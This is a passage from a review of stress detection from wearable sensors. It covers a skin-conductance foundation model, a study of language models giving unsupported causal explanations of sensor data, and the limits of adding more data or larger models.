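The newest of these models covers skin conductance. In *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public datasets containing about 23,000 hours of recordings from 731 people. They trained their model, UME, on part of this collection and tested it on the rest, including data from two sensors absent from the training data. UME did better than models using generic summary features, but only about as well as those using features specialists designed for skin conductance. Balanced accuracy rarely exceeded 0.7 and varied considerably between tasks and users.

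Performance improved as Alchieri and colleagues added pretraining data, so a larger collection might raise these scores. However, at least 13,000 of the 23,000 hours come from datasets collected for sleep monitoring, and only 100 come from a dataset of nurses at work. Adding more sleep data may greatly improve how a model represents skin conductance but do little to help it detect stress during a work shift.

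### Explanations from language models

Language models can turn sensor data into a written explanation of why someone had an unusual day. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how often such explanations go beyond the evidence. They used three studies of American students and selected 829 days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below its recent level. Three small language models explained each day several times, producing 14,922 explanations.

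Another language model then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, such as whether it named a cause that the data did not support. Explanations produced by a simple request had two or three faults on average, most commonly an unsupported cause. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal.

Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies. Instructing the models to stay within the evidence and admit gaps reduced the average number of faults by about 40%. Supplying more data, first on conversations and phone use, then on matters such as deadlines or location, made faults less frequent in two datasets and made no overall difference in the third. For GPT-5-nano, however, faults became slightly more frequent in all three. A deadline on the calendar gives a model a plausible explanation for a student's short night's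 sleep, but it does not show that the deadline kept the student awake.

Two of the researchers also rated 100 explanations and agreed fairly well with each other. This suggests that people can apply the questions consistently, but does not show that the judging model applied them correctly. Larger language models may make fewer unsupported claims than the three small ones did, but they still could not learn from a step count that an employee's child was ill. A manager who received a fluent explanation might not realise that the stated cause was a guess.

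### Will more data and larger models close the gap?

Larger pretrained models may improve stress detection. In language and image recognition, such models overcame many problems that researchers had tried to solve by hand, and both Pulse-PPG and UME show some of the same benefits. Alchieri and colleagues list a private model trained on about 40 million hours of wearable data from 165,000 people, well over a thousand times as many hours as their own collection. Outsiders cannot test that model on workers, so the public results do not show how much larger training sets could improve stress detection.

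More data can reduce the effect of random error. If each stress rating is off by one point at random, the average of 100 ratings of similar moments is off by only about 0.1 points. Training data from a wider range of people are also more likely to include someone whose body reacts like a new employee's.

But more data and more complex models do not always help. When Xiao and colleagues added 12 people from WESAD to their training set, HHISS became slightly less accurate on people with opioid use disorder. More complex, attention-based networks also did worse on them. In FEEL's tests across 19 datasets, models trained on some real-life datasets performed poorly on another.

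There is also a limit that no amount of similar data can remove. Suppose 100 windows contain identical sensor readings, 60 from people who have just climbed the stairs and 40 from people who have just had an argument. A model has to give the same answer for all of them, so it can be right at most 60 times. In general, if *p* is the share of stressed windows among those with the same readings, then:

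$$\text{highest possible accuracy}=\text{average of }\max(p,\,1-p)$$

More windows would let the model estimate *p* more precisely but would not change it. A pressure sensor that detects climbing could separate the two groups. Many other causes, such as worry about a relative or a drug that speeds up the heart, have no comparable sensor and can be identified only if employees disclose them.

Confounds that the sensors do record are easier to deal with, provided that the data come from varied workplaces. In the earlier example of two offices, meetings were stressful in one and pleasant in the other. A model trained on a thousand offices like the first would only link meetings to stress more strongly. Adding offices like the second would show that the link is unreliable, and a method like HHISS could use the difference between offices if it treated each workplace as a separate environment.

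A larger model or more data may not fix disputed labels. If employees understate their stress because their manager can see the answers, a larger model could score better just by predicting those understated reports more accurately. People also have to decide whether "stress" should mean a racing heart or a feeling of being overwhelmed before they can label any data, so collecting more cannot settle that question.
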